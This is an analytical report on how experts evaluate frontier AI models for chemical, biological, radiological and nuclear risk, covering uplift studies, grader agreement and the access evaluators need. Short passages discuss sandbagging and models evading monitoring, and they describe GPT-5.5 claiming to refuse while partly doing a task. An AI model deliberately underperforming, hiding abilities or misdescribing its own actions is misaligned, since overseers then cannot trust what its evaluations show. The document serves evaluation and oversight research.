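Experts then write the tasks. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a test in which subject-matter experts collected images of chemical structures and wrote prompts about each one. They supplied accurate answers to the safe prompts and criteria for refusing the dangerous ones. A model had to recognise the chemical, assess its hazards and decide whether to answer. Whether a prompt is safe can depend on a detail that a non-chemist would miss.

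Experts need to check each other's work, which a team with only one specialist in a subject cannot do. Two specialists with doctorates in international relations wrote the scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests the policies that models recommend to states. Each reviewed the other's scenarios, and a third reviewer then checked them.

Experts also take the tests themselves to set a baseline, and its meaning depends on their specialties. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an expert baseline of 43.3% on the chemistry part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.2% on the same questions. Chemistry is broad, and a specialist in polymers may know little toxicology, so a reader who does not know which experts set the baseline cannot tell whether the model outscored the relevant specialists or only chemists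 in general.

After the model answers, experts grade the answers and interpret the results. Interpretation is a separate task because a score doesn't by itself give the probability of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for this in cybersecurity, asking experts to estimate probabilities using information from a benchmark called Cybench. The paper describes the method as promising but in need of improvement. For CBRN, the experts would have to know both how attacks tend to fail and what the benchmark measures.

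These jobs are hard to hand from one team to another. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that interpreting a test's results accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed. An official who receives a score may therefore need to talk to the people who wrote the questions.

### What goes wrong when a team lacks one kind of knowledge

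**Scientific knowledge.** *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist who has worked on AI evaluation, argues that when mostly biologists design "chem-bio" tests, the datasets fill up with pathogens and the chemistry shrinks to questions about named hazardous substances. Such tests may check whether a model knows that a compound is toxic but miss the ability that matters, which is planning the compound's production or working out why a reaction failed.

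A commenter on the essay objects that biology deserves priority because a pathogen can cause a pandemic and a chemical cannot. The chemist largely accepts this but replies that chemistry has its own capabilities and failure modes. Biology's larger worst case is a reason to spend more on it, but a biology test still doesn't measure what a model can do in chemistry.

*Laboratory skill.* The essay's examples of tacit knowledge include adapting to cracked glassware and noticing that a mixture "doesn't look right". A grader who has never done such work may give full marks to instructions that are correct but useless to a beginner. The novices in the Active Site trial, who rated YouTube above any single LLM, seem to have had the same problem when trying to follow instructions.

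*Knowledge of violent groups.* A scientifically sound plan can still fail because the police find out about it. Scientists are not specifically trained to judge that risk. Terrorism specialists are, but they may miss errors in the science.

Evaluators also need expertise in measuring what AI models can do. Subject experts who are new to AI can mistake a refusal for ignorance, or try one prompt and take the answer as the model's best. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, has plenty of chemists. But its scientific advisers' report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that OPCW staff will need access to expertise in data science, software engineering and AI governance to be informed evaluators of AI tools.

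Even a well-established exam for people can fail as a test of an AI model. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) notes that many questions in the US exam for reactor operators depend on a figure. A text-only version would silently drop the questions that require reading engineering diagrams. Examiners of human operators never have to consider this problem because every candidate can see the figures.

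### The Threshold Exceedance study

The most ambitious attempt to combine these kinds of expertise came in July 2026 from Amazon and an outside firm, Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for who counts as a non-expert, which attacks a study must cover, and how much a model must help before the uplift is material, then applies them to an unreleased model. Participants wrote plans for hypothetical attacks in all four domains, and nobody carried out any part of them.

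In chemistry, biology and the radiological domain, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject and could not have completed a degree in it. The nuclear domain had no minimum, but participants could not have taken more than two courses in nuclear science. The recruiters invited more than 7,000 people, vetted over 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527.

Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners because they could not act on a model's advice, and skilled people because they could already plan an attack without it. The second reason is weaker because some developers' policies, including Anthropic's, also cover expert teams, and this study cannot show whether a model helps them.

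The participants worked in three groups:

- The control group wrote plans in one day using ordinary internet search.
- The treatment group had the model from the start and also worked for one day.
- The crossover group wrote plans with search alone and came back on another day to revise them with the model.

The study measures generative uplift, the benefit of having the model when writing a plan from scratch, by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the search-only plans. It measures revisionist uplift, the benefit of using the model to improve an existing plan, by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with their originals. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any improvement in the revised plans could come from a second four-hour session and a fresh look.

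Two panels judged the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The technical panel had 46 places: 12 chemical, 12 biological, 11 radiological and 11 nuclear. The operational panel had 32 experts on terrorism, organised crime or security, who worked across the domains. Two experts from each panel scored each plan, and either panel added a third when its two disagreed widely, so each plan received four to six reviews.

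Gupta and colleagues give the total number of experts as 67, although the two panels add up to 78. They also say that the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, and the figures fit if 11 people covered both kinds of plan. In that case, each of those 11 would have scored about 62 plans before any extra reviews, compared with about 30 for each chemist or biologist.

Uplift counted as material if at least one score improved by 10% or more of its scale, the improvement was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and this held for both generative and revisionist uplift. Only the radiological domain met this standard. The table also shows the share of conversations in which experts rated the model's instruction at least as good as an expert's, and each panel's average estimate of the chance that plans made with the model would lead to successful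 delivery. In the nuclear domain, delivery means delivery of material, not of a finished weapon.

| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivery, technical panel | Chance of delivery, operational panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 14% |

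The model gave expert-level instruction about as often in chemistry as in the radiological domain, yet only the radiological plans got materially better. Grading only the model's answers would have made the two domains look equally worrying. This is a strong reason to have experts judge what people produce with a model as well as what the model writes.

The two panels also gave different estimates for biology. The operational experts put the chance of delivery more than three times as high as the technical experts did, and their average estimate for the chance of mass casualties was 19.6%, compared with the technical experts' 2.6%. Gupta and colleagues compared the lower figure with a 4% threshold based on past plots, so biology passed. With only the operational panel, it would have failed by a wide margin. Using the lower figure makes sense because an attack has to succeed both technically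 and operationally.

The findings need qualifying because Amazon ran the study on its own model, helped set the thresholds and decided what to do about the results. Nemesys supplied outside expertise, but this was not a third-party evaluation in the sense used here. Amazon says it added radiological safeguards and that the model then passed a retest, but it gives no retest scores.

The experts' figures are also estimates of what would happen if someone tried to carry out the plans. Gupta and colleagues accept that researchers can't ethically check these estimates.

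The "No" entries are weaker evidence than they look. Each domain had about 45 people in the treatment group (35 in the radiological one) and roughly twice as many search-only plans for comparison. If, for illustration, the study made 20 comparisons in a domain, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a generative effect only if that effect was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The 10% rule can also exclude important changes. On a probability scale, the threshold is 10 percentage points, so a model that raised the chance of success from 1% to 10% would fall just short of it.

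The radiological result is harder to dismiss because it passed a demanding test. However, Gupta and colleagues emphasise the generative gains when discussing it, although their rule also requires revisionist gains. It is also a single result from one model. Its best use would be to prompt an outside group to repeat the radiological part.

### How far graders agree

Expert grades are useful only if other qualified experts would give similar ones. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two graders agree, but this can mislead when most answers deserve the same mark. Suppose two experts each judge 90% of plans unworkable. They would agree on 82% of plans by chance alone (0.9 squared plus 0.1 squared). If they agree on 90%, they exceed chance by only 8 of a possible 18 percentage points. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is then 0.44, which most researchers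 would call moderate.

Gupta and colleagues report no such coefficient. They called in an extra expert when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability. This rule catches the worst disagreements but allows many smaller ones. For example, one expert could put the chance of success at 2% and another at 30%, fifteen times as high, without triggering a further review.

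Disagreement between graders also makes a study more likely to find no uplift even when a model helps. If half of the variation in scores comes from the graders rather than the plans, the study needs twice as many plans to detect the same effect. An evaluator who reports no uplift should therefore publish a measure of grader agreement for each domain, because some panels may be less consistent than others.

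### How well public tests cover each domain

Biology is well ahead of the other fields. Besides the benchmarks already described, *LifeSciBench*, an OpenAI preprint, sets expert-level tasks in reasoning and data analysis across applied life science. Biology has so many tests that Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote a RAND report, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, on what the scores mean. Studies of people also concentrate on biology. Nine of the ten earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues list dealt wholly or mainly with it.

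Chemistry has more benchmarks than its reputation suggests. One of the people behind ChemBench, a test of general chemistry, recalls in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that a search for existing benchmarks turned up nothing suitable. Several safety tests are now available:

- *SoSBench* (2025) has 3,000 prompts across six scientific fields including chemistry. Its designers started from laws and regulations and used a language model to expand the set.
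- ChemSafetyBench has more than 30,000 samples, according to the blog post *Mind the Chemical Gap*.
- CHEMRISK, which *EAIRA* (2025) describes, addresses the needs of bodies such as the US Department of Energy. The published results are preliminary and cover two models on part of the test.
- *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026) tests AI agents in chemistry and materials science.

DualChem, from Scale AI and CAISSI, is another.

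The bigger problem is that the results of these tests are hard to interpret. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses five chemistry tests, and only WMDP has a human expert baseline. Two of the five measure refusals, and DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3% of the prompts on one and 47.6% on the other. Readers can't tell from these rates whether the model is cautious about chemistry unless they know which prompts each test contains. Chemistry also has nothing like the Active Site laboratory trial.

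Many documents that mention chemistry in their titles or headings deal mainly with biology. The "Chemical & Biological" part of the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* assesses two capability areas, both in biology. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) relies heavily on biology benchmarks for its automated CBRN tests. The US government asked for advice on chemical and biological AI models, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) makes recommendations only for biological ones. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, discusses misuse largely by analogy with studies of biological risk.

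*Mind the Chemical Gap* makes the related complaint that chemistry tests check whether a model knows or refuses dangerous chemistry, but never whether it could help an analyst detect a weapons programme. Such a test would be useful, but it would measure a benefit to defenders and so wouldn't fill the gap in measuring risk. The post also claims that the OPCW has acknowledged the imbalance between chemistry and biology, but the summary of the OPCW report doesn't mention one.

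Scores on the existing nuclear benchmarks don't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) has about 1,240 questions on nuclear engineering, and the reactor-operator exam tests knowledge needed at a power station. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark tests judgement about policy. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents it as joint work with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

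Some tests of nuclear and radiological weapons knowledge take place in private. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google had an outside group red-team its model in both areas. The group found that the answers were accurate but lacked the technical detail needed to act on them. It did not measure uplift. This result seems more reassuring than the Threshold Exceedance result, but the two are compatible because the models were different and an answer that is no use on its own could still improve a beginner's plan.

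The radiological domain has the least public coverage of the four. Evaluators usually group it with nuclear weapons, although the two pose very different technical problems for an attacker. If the Threshold Exceedance result holds up, the radiological domain is also the only one where a controlled study has found material uplift by the study's own standard.

### Why the experts are hard to find

There are few CBRN specialists. Gupta and colleagues accepted people at an advanced stage of a relevant PhD, people with specific weapons expertise and, for the radiological and nuclear panels, people with decades of technical work at reactors. These criteria are sensible, but they can admit people who are not weapons specialists, such as reactor engineers and doctoral students in organic chemistry. The same people also work on multiple projects. Ackerman and Wilson of Nemesys, for example, also worked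 on the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark.

Secrecy further reduces the number of available experts, especially in the nuclear domain. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk alone. An evaluator without access to classified information may not know which facts are still secret, and so cannot tell whether a model has revealed one. An expert with access may recognise the problem at once but be unable to tell colleagues the reason for the grade.

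Working with classified information requires a security clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues say that some people in private industry can get one, but that private organizations would find it difficult to develop tests from classified material on a large scale, and impossible to do so with the most sensitive material. A university group with many foreign researchers would probably find it even harder.

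Security clearances matter much less in biology. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for them, because much of the work tests abilities that are not sensitive in themselves, such as troubleshooting a laboratory method. That may be one reason why independent groups have made so much more progress in biology. A lot of chemistry could presumably be tested in the same way, so secrecy does little to explain why it lags behind.

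Evaluators also compete for staff with AI companies and governments. Some developers employ people with security clearances. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that cleared OpenAI researchers would review possible uses of its models in nuclear security and advise on AI safety. Companies can probably pay such people more than a non-profit or a university can. There seem to be no published figures on pay or departures among CBRN evaluators, so it is unclear how much competition matters compared with a simple lack of experts.

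### Which remedies look promising

Partnering with government laboratories is the obvious way to get expertise in nuclear weapons, and it has been done before. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes early government tests of Claude and reports that a presidential memorandum had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, later built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

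According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, and the developers wrote more than 300 artificial prompts. The agency then confirmed whether the classifier had judged them correctly. The classifier's reported accuracy was 96%. This division of work let the agency's specialists contribute their knowledge by listing indicators and checking results, without teaching a company how to design weapons. A third-party evaluator could use the same arrangement to check its questions or its grading.

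So far, the best-known partnerships are between governments and developers, and little of what they learn reaches anyone else. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the standards in the US government's voluntary testing framework were confidential and that nobody had to publish the results.

Such partnerships also depend on politics. In June 2026, the US administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models. The same month, the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that the company had been working with US intelligence agencies on cybersecurity tests. Technical cooperation can evidently continue during a dispute, but a small evaluator with less to offer could not rely on this.

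Governments can also contract outside experts to develop tests with them. Thurnherr and colleagues note that this brings in specialised skills and still allows access to classified information, but requires more coordination. The right arrangement probably differs by domain. Government laboratories would have to lead on nuclear weapons, joint projects such as DualChem suit the more sensitive parts of chemistry, and independent groups can do much of the biology themselves.

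Evaluators that need a specialist only occasionally would benefit from sharing a pool of experts. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has proposed a public-private forum in which government, industry and biosecurity experts exchange information, and a similar body could keep a list of vetted graders. The Threshold Exceedance study offers some evidence that sharing works, since its 32 operational experts served all four domains. But if the same few experts write, grade and interpret most of the tests, their blind spots will appear in all of those tests, and agreement between evaluators will be weaker evidence than it seems. A pool should therefore keep the people who write a test separate from those who grade it.

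Training can widen the pool of qualified evaluators, though slowly. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with the first participants in a programme that gives mid-career nuclear-policy professionals some technical knowledge of AI. There is no evidence yet on how they use that knowledge, and a policy professional who understands AI still can't grade an answer about radiation physics. Programmes for working chemists and health physicists would do more for evaluation. Teaching a chemist to run an evaluation and interpret the statistics should be much quicker than giving a software engineer years of laboratory experience.

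Automated graders could save the most expert time, which is one of the main costs of an evaluation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do a first round of scoring for human experts to check, but warn that this would need careful calibration against all-human grading. Experts may also be swayed by the machine's score if they see it first, so they should grade their sample without seeing it.

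Evaluators will be most tempted to skip expert review where experts are scarcest, so the risk of undetected errors is greatest there. *NuclearQAv2* used language models both to generate some of its questions and to evaluate the responses. With this method, an error that the models share can enter the answer key, and answers that repeat it can be marked correct. On non-weapons engineering questions, the result is a misleading score, but in a weapons test, a grader might miss a dangerous answer because it lacked the knowledge to recognise one.

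If an automated grader agrees with experts on about 90% of answers, evaluators can estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points from a random sample of only about 140 answers. They would need a separate sample for each domain. Two experts should mark every answer, so that evaluators can compare how often the grader disagrees with experts and how often experts disagree with each other. With a panel of 11, each expert would mark about 25 answers per sample.

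## What access to AI models do evaluators need?

The access an evaluator needs depends on the conclusion it wants to draw. For CBRN work, evaluators gain the most from having two versions of the same model, one with the safeguards that users will face and one without them, and enough time to test both. Looking inside the model would make it easier to rule out hidden abilities, but as of January 2026, no developer that keeps its model files private (a "closed" model) seems to have given outsiders full access to the model's internal workings.

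### What each kind of access lets an evaluator conclude

A commercial model usually has two layers of protection. Developers train the model itself to refuse some requests, and they add separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. Switching off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place. Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", that has no filters and has not learned to refuse. Evaluators need this version to establish what the underlying model can do, and they need the protected product to test how it responds to dangerous requests. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Uuk (2026) asks the EU to secure access to both.

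The version evaluators test also has to match the one the developer releases. Outside evaluators often test checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model taken during training. If the developer then changes the model, nobody can be sure the results apply to the released version without rerunning the tests.

Evaluators also need control over tools and settings, such as web search and reasoning time, because a low score without them shows only that the model failed under worse conditions than an attacker would face. They also benefit from seeing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that seeing this prompt can help evaluators tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it was following an instruction.

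A cap on queries can cause an evaluator to miss rare safeguard failures entirely. If a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who can send 300 prompts has only a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 prompts.

Evaluators need fewer queries if the developer shares log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. If a model gets a multiple-choice question right 70% of the time, evaluators would have to run the question many times to estimate that rate, but they can read it directly from the log-probabilities. This works less well for models that reason at length before they answer, because the final probabilities depend on the reasoning in that particular run.

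Short tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they give weak evidence that a model lacks one. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, since they have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat runs that failed. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. During longer access, the developer may change the model, and the evaluator would then need a few more days with the final version to check that the main results still hold.

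Background information helps evaluators interpret what they find. Without knowing what the training data contained, they may be unable to tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had already seen the test questions. They also can't check a developer's claims if they can't see its own results. Developers sometimes offer a short assurance instead. OpenAI, for example, told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. This assurance was of some use, but METR could not verify it.

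The last kind of access is to the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths:

- Black-box access is limited to prompts and outputs, even if the model is a helpful-only version.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, and the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data.
- White-box access lets the evaluator examine and alter the model's internal states and use more flexible kinds of fine-tuning.

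Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so evaluators who cannot fine-tune a model have a less reliable estimate of the most it can do. White-box methods may also help to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model in a test. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) concluded that, without deep access to internal systems, ordinary pre-release tests cannot establish whether further training would make such models better behaved or only better at evading monitoring. METR was concerned with a model's conduct rather than CBRN, but a model that hides its behaviour could also hide its knowledge of biology. That possibility matters most when a model scores low, because one that outscores every expert is already a concern whether or not it is sandbagging.

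### GPT-5.5: a week with a model that could still refuse

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters but left the model's trained refusals in place.

SecureBio ran four knowledge tests on the later checkpoint, using a very high reasoning setting. Three were the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and SecureBio's similar tests on molecular biology and human pathogens. The fourth, World-Class Bio, has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model scored between 52.0% and 64.7%. It beat every human expert who had taken the tests except one, who had answered only two World-Class Bio questions.

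The model refused almost no questions on these tests (4.9% of World-Class Bio and 0.1% or less of the others), so the lack of a helpful-only version did little harm. Refusals did complicate comparisons with other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better on the pathogen test when SecureBio counted only the questions each model had answered, but it had refused more than 90% of the test's questions, so that score is a poor guide to its ability.

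Refusals were a much bigger problem on longer tasks. ABLE, one of SecureBio's agentic tests, has nine tasks in which a model uses biological AI tools to design proteins. GPT-5.5 refused so often on most of them that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the few runs left. Grading was also difficult because the model sometimes said it was refusing and then did part of the task anyway. Counting those runs as failures would understate the help a user got, but counting them as ordinary attempts would hide the refusal.

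Three biologists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the checkpoints. The answers the model gave were impressive, but it tended to refuse questions in the specialities of two of the three, so SecureBio could not establish the full extent of its knowledge in those areas.

Because the checkpoint lacked filters, SecureBio could not assess the finished GPT-5.5. The checkpoint refused fewer dangerous requests than GPT-5.4 had on BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals. But GPT-5.4 had its filters on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well the finished GPT-5.5 would refuse. It also did not test systematically whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. OpenAI had left too many safeguards in place for SecureBio to assess the underlying model. SecureBio judged overall that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work remained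 a critical biosecurity concern.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) presents most of this fairly, including SecureBio's overall concern, the limits that refusals placed on the analysis, and the lack of systematic jailbreak testing. OpenAI adds that the checkpoints differed slightly from the released model and that SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the final version.

OpenAI and SecureBio describe the safeguards differently. OpenAI writes that the checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model, but SecureBio describes their behaviour as consistent with that of earlier models such as GPT-5.4. SecureBio's published report gives little support for OpenAI's wording. OpenAI also omits SecureBio's scores and its warning that the model's safer replies occasionally contained dual-use information (information with both peaceful and harmful uses).

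CAISSI had better access to GPT-5.5 than SecureBio did. According to OpenAI, CAISSI received both a representative launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals. It compared GPT-5.5 with the helpful-only version of GPT-5 and found no sign of a broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security. SecureBio could not have made that comparison fairly, because GPT-5.5's refusals would have caused some of the difference between the models. SecureBio went without a reduced-refusal version even though OpenAI had evidently prepared one by then.

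### GPT-5.6 Sol: the same model with and without refusals

OpenAI provided more access to its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a representative launch candidate and a railfree version of the same checkpoint. The biological content filters were again off. The Sol scores below come from OpenAI's system card and are for the strongest configurations SecureBio tested.

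| Test | GPT-5.5, April checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol, strongest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% | 68.3% |

The largest gain is on World-Class Bio, but its size depends on which GPT-5.5 score is the baseline. The table suggests a gain of 15 percentage points. SecureBio and OpenAI both put it at about nine, because the later comparison gives GPT-5.5 a score of 59.7%, which is 6.5 points higher than its April score. That difference may come from changes OpenAI made before release, or from different settings or tools. Either way, a reader who took the April score as a measure of the released model would have underestimated it.

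The railfree version mattered most on a test related to DNA synthesis screening, the checks that suppliers make before they fill an order for DNA. The launch candidate refused the task. The railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before, although SecureBio judged that its solution would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. With the access it had in April, SecureBio would probably have seen only the refusal and not learned how well the model could do the task.

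On other tasks, removing the refusals made little difference. ReproBAIT measures how well an AI agent can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it. The launch candidate recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, and the railfree version recovered 85%. On ABLE, the launch candidate refused the highest-level planning but did better than any other model on every task it attempted.

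SecureBio's specialists also manually questioned the railfree version. They reported "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, but found that people still had to make up for the model's poor judgement. Both findings are the specialists' impressions, since there was no control group.

SecureBio tested the safeguards after the limited release. On BioTIER, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of harmless ones, while the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. This result and the railfree results measure different things, and SecureBio needed access to the model both with its safeguards and railfree to get them. SecureBio's published accounts of its GPT-5.5 and Sol tests don't mention fine-tuning either model or inspecting its internals.

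OpenAI's summary of the Sol work is more informative than the one for GPT-5.5 because it includes the scores. It also reports SecureBio's conclusion that the model could give substantial help to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. However, each knowledge score comes from whichever version of the model did best, and OpenAI does not say which version that was. The summary also does not mention the BioTIER result, which came after the limited release and showed that the model failed to refuse a third of the high-risk prompts.

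### What the EU Code requires

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to let independent evaluators test their models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the RUSI study, quote its promise of "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Charnock and colleagues go through the provisions in more detail:

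- At least 20 business days is an appropriate length for most evaluations of systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Code covers.
- Evaluation teams should get the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results, where these are appropriate to the risk and the method.
- Evaluators must assess how well the safeguards work, including when someone is trying to defeat them.
- For monitoring after release, outside evaluators should get the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning.

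The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. It mentions three standards that could count as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Black-box, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, written reasoning and control over filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
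| AL2, state of the art | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3, more innovative | Adds full access to internal states and filters | Adds full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

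It is debatable whether AL1 is the legal minimum. The requirement to share versions with few safeguards applies to monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues extend it to tests before release because they think the costs and security risks are similar before and after release. A developer could reply that a leak does more commercial damage before release.

SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 fell short of even AL1, in both time and model versions. Its four days with Astra also fell short, at least on time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the versions that AL1 calls for. Charnock and colleagues based their levels on public information about what developers provide, and acknowledge that the levels may not match actual practice. This evidence suggests that their "best practice" is closer to what the Code asks for than to what a well-connected evaluator can expect.

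The same label can also cover different access. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels but place a model's raw reasoning and its system prompt in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues place them in AL1. A developer that withholds both could truthfully claim to have given AL1 access under Hurel and colleagues' version but not under Charnock and colleagues'. Reporting each item separately is safer for evaluators, especially since one long list can obscure how much more a CBRN test depends on a helpful-only version than on, say, log-probabilities.

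The European Commission has proposed much stronger powers for its own evaluations. According to Uuk, its draft regulation of March 2026 would let it demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the computers that run it, and anything the developer's own employees can use. The draft sets no minimum length for an evaluation, and Uuk wants it to state that the Commission can have versions of the model with and without safeguards. These powers would help outside experts whom the Commission appoints, but not groups that want to test a model on their own initiative.

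### Why developers hold back

Developers worry that an evaluator, or someone who hacks one, could steal the model or learn how to copy it. A leaked list of weaknesses in the filters would help attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. Outside tests also take up staff time and can delay a launch.

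Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which dangers. They drew mainly on three workshops and considered only closed models. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, not that an attack is likely. Some of the ratings are as follows:

| Access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental exposure |
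|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of their real examples don't involve evaluators. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied its models by mass querying them through OpenAI's ordinary commercial service. A case much closer to evaluator access began in February 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers. The full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. However, Meta had given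 the researchers the model's weights, which evaluators rarely need.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let outsiders work through a controlled connection, or invite them to its offices for the most sensitive tests. Charnock and colleagues also propose confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and limits on what each person can see, all of which are routine in other industries. They suggest that a single contact person and agreed standards would save developers some staff time. METR sees value in developers sharing technical details with an evaluator who keeps them confidential.

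Developers have already granted some of this access, and Hurel and colleagues do not report any leak as a result. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and US government institutes several versions of their safeguards and details of how these worked and where they were weak. A non-profit may have weaker security than a government institute, so a developer can reasonably ask it to pass a security check first. But fear that the weights will be stolen is not a good reason to refuse access to a helpful-only version over a controlled connection, because the evaluator never holds the weights. The remaining dangers are that someone misuses the version or steals the login. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and expiring credentials to protect against stolen logins.

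People who favour wider access disagree about fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues say that AL2, which includes it, is unlikely to pose significant security risks, while Hurel and colleagues rate changes to a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. They differ partly because Hurel and colleagues' category also includes direct editing of the weights. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers cannot plant a fault in the product that everyone else uses. But fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, making it as dangerous in the wrong hands as any other helpful-only model. A developer that already supplies a helpful-only version therefore takes on less extra risk by allowing fine-tuning than Hurel and colleagues' rating suggests.

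Logging is harder to resolve. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers record and review evaluators' sessions, which would help catch anyone trying to copy a model. But AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its questions, and under the Commission's draft, the Commission could order a developer to switch off logging that could track its tests. One compromise is to record who connected, when, and how many queries they sent, but not the contents of those queries. This would expose mass copying but not one person asking a helpful-only model for something dangerous, so the evaluator would have to keep its own records and take responsibility for its staff.

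### What a university can do with public access

A university laboratory without an agreement has to wait until a model goes on sale, so it can't warn anyone before the launch. With a staged release like GPT-5.6 Sol's, it may have to wait longer. Once it has access, it faces the same safeguards and query limits as any other customer, so it can't establish what the underlying model can do. It may also lose its account for asking the questions a CBRN test requires, since researchers have little legal protection.

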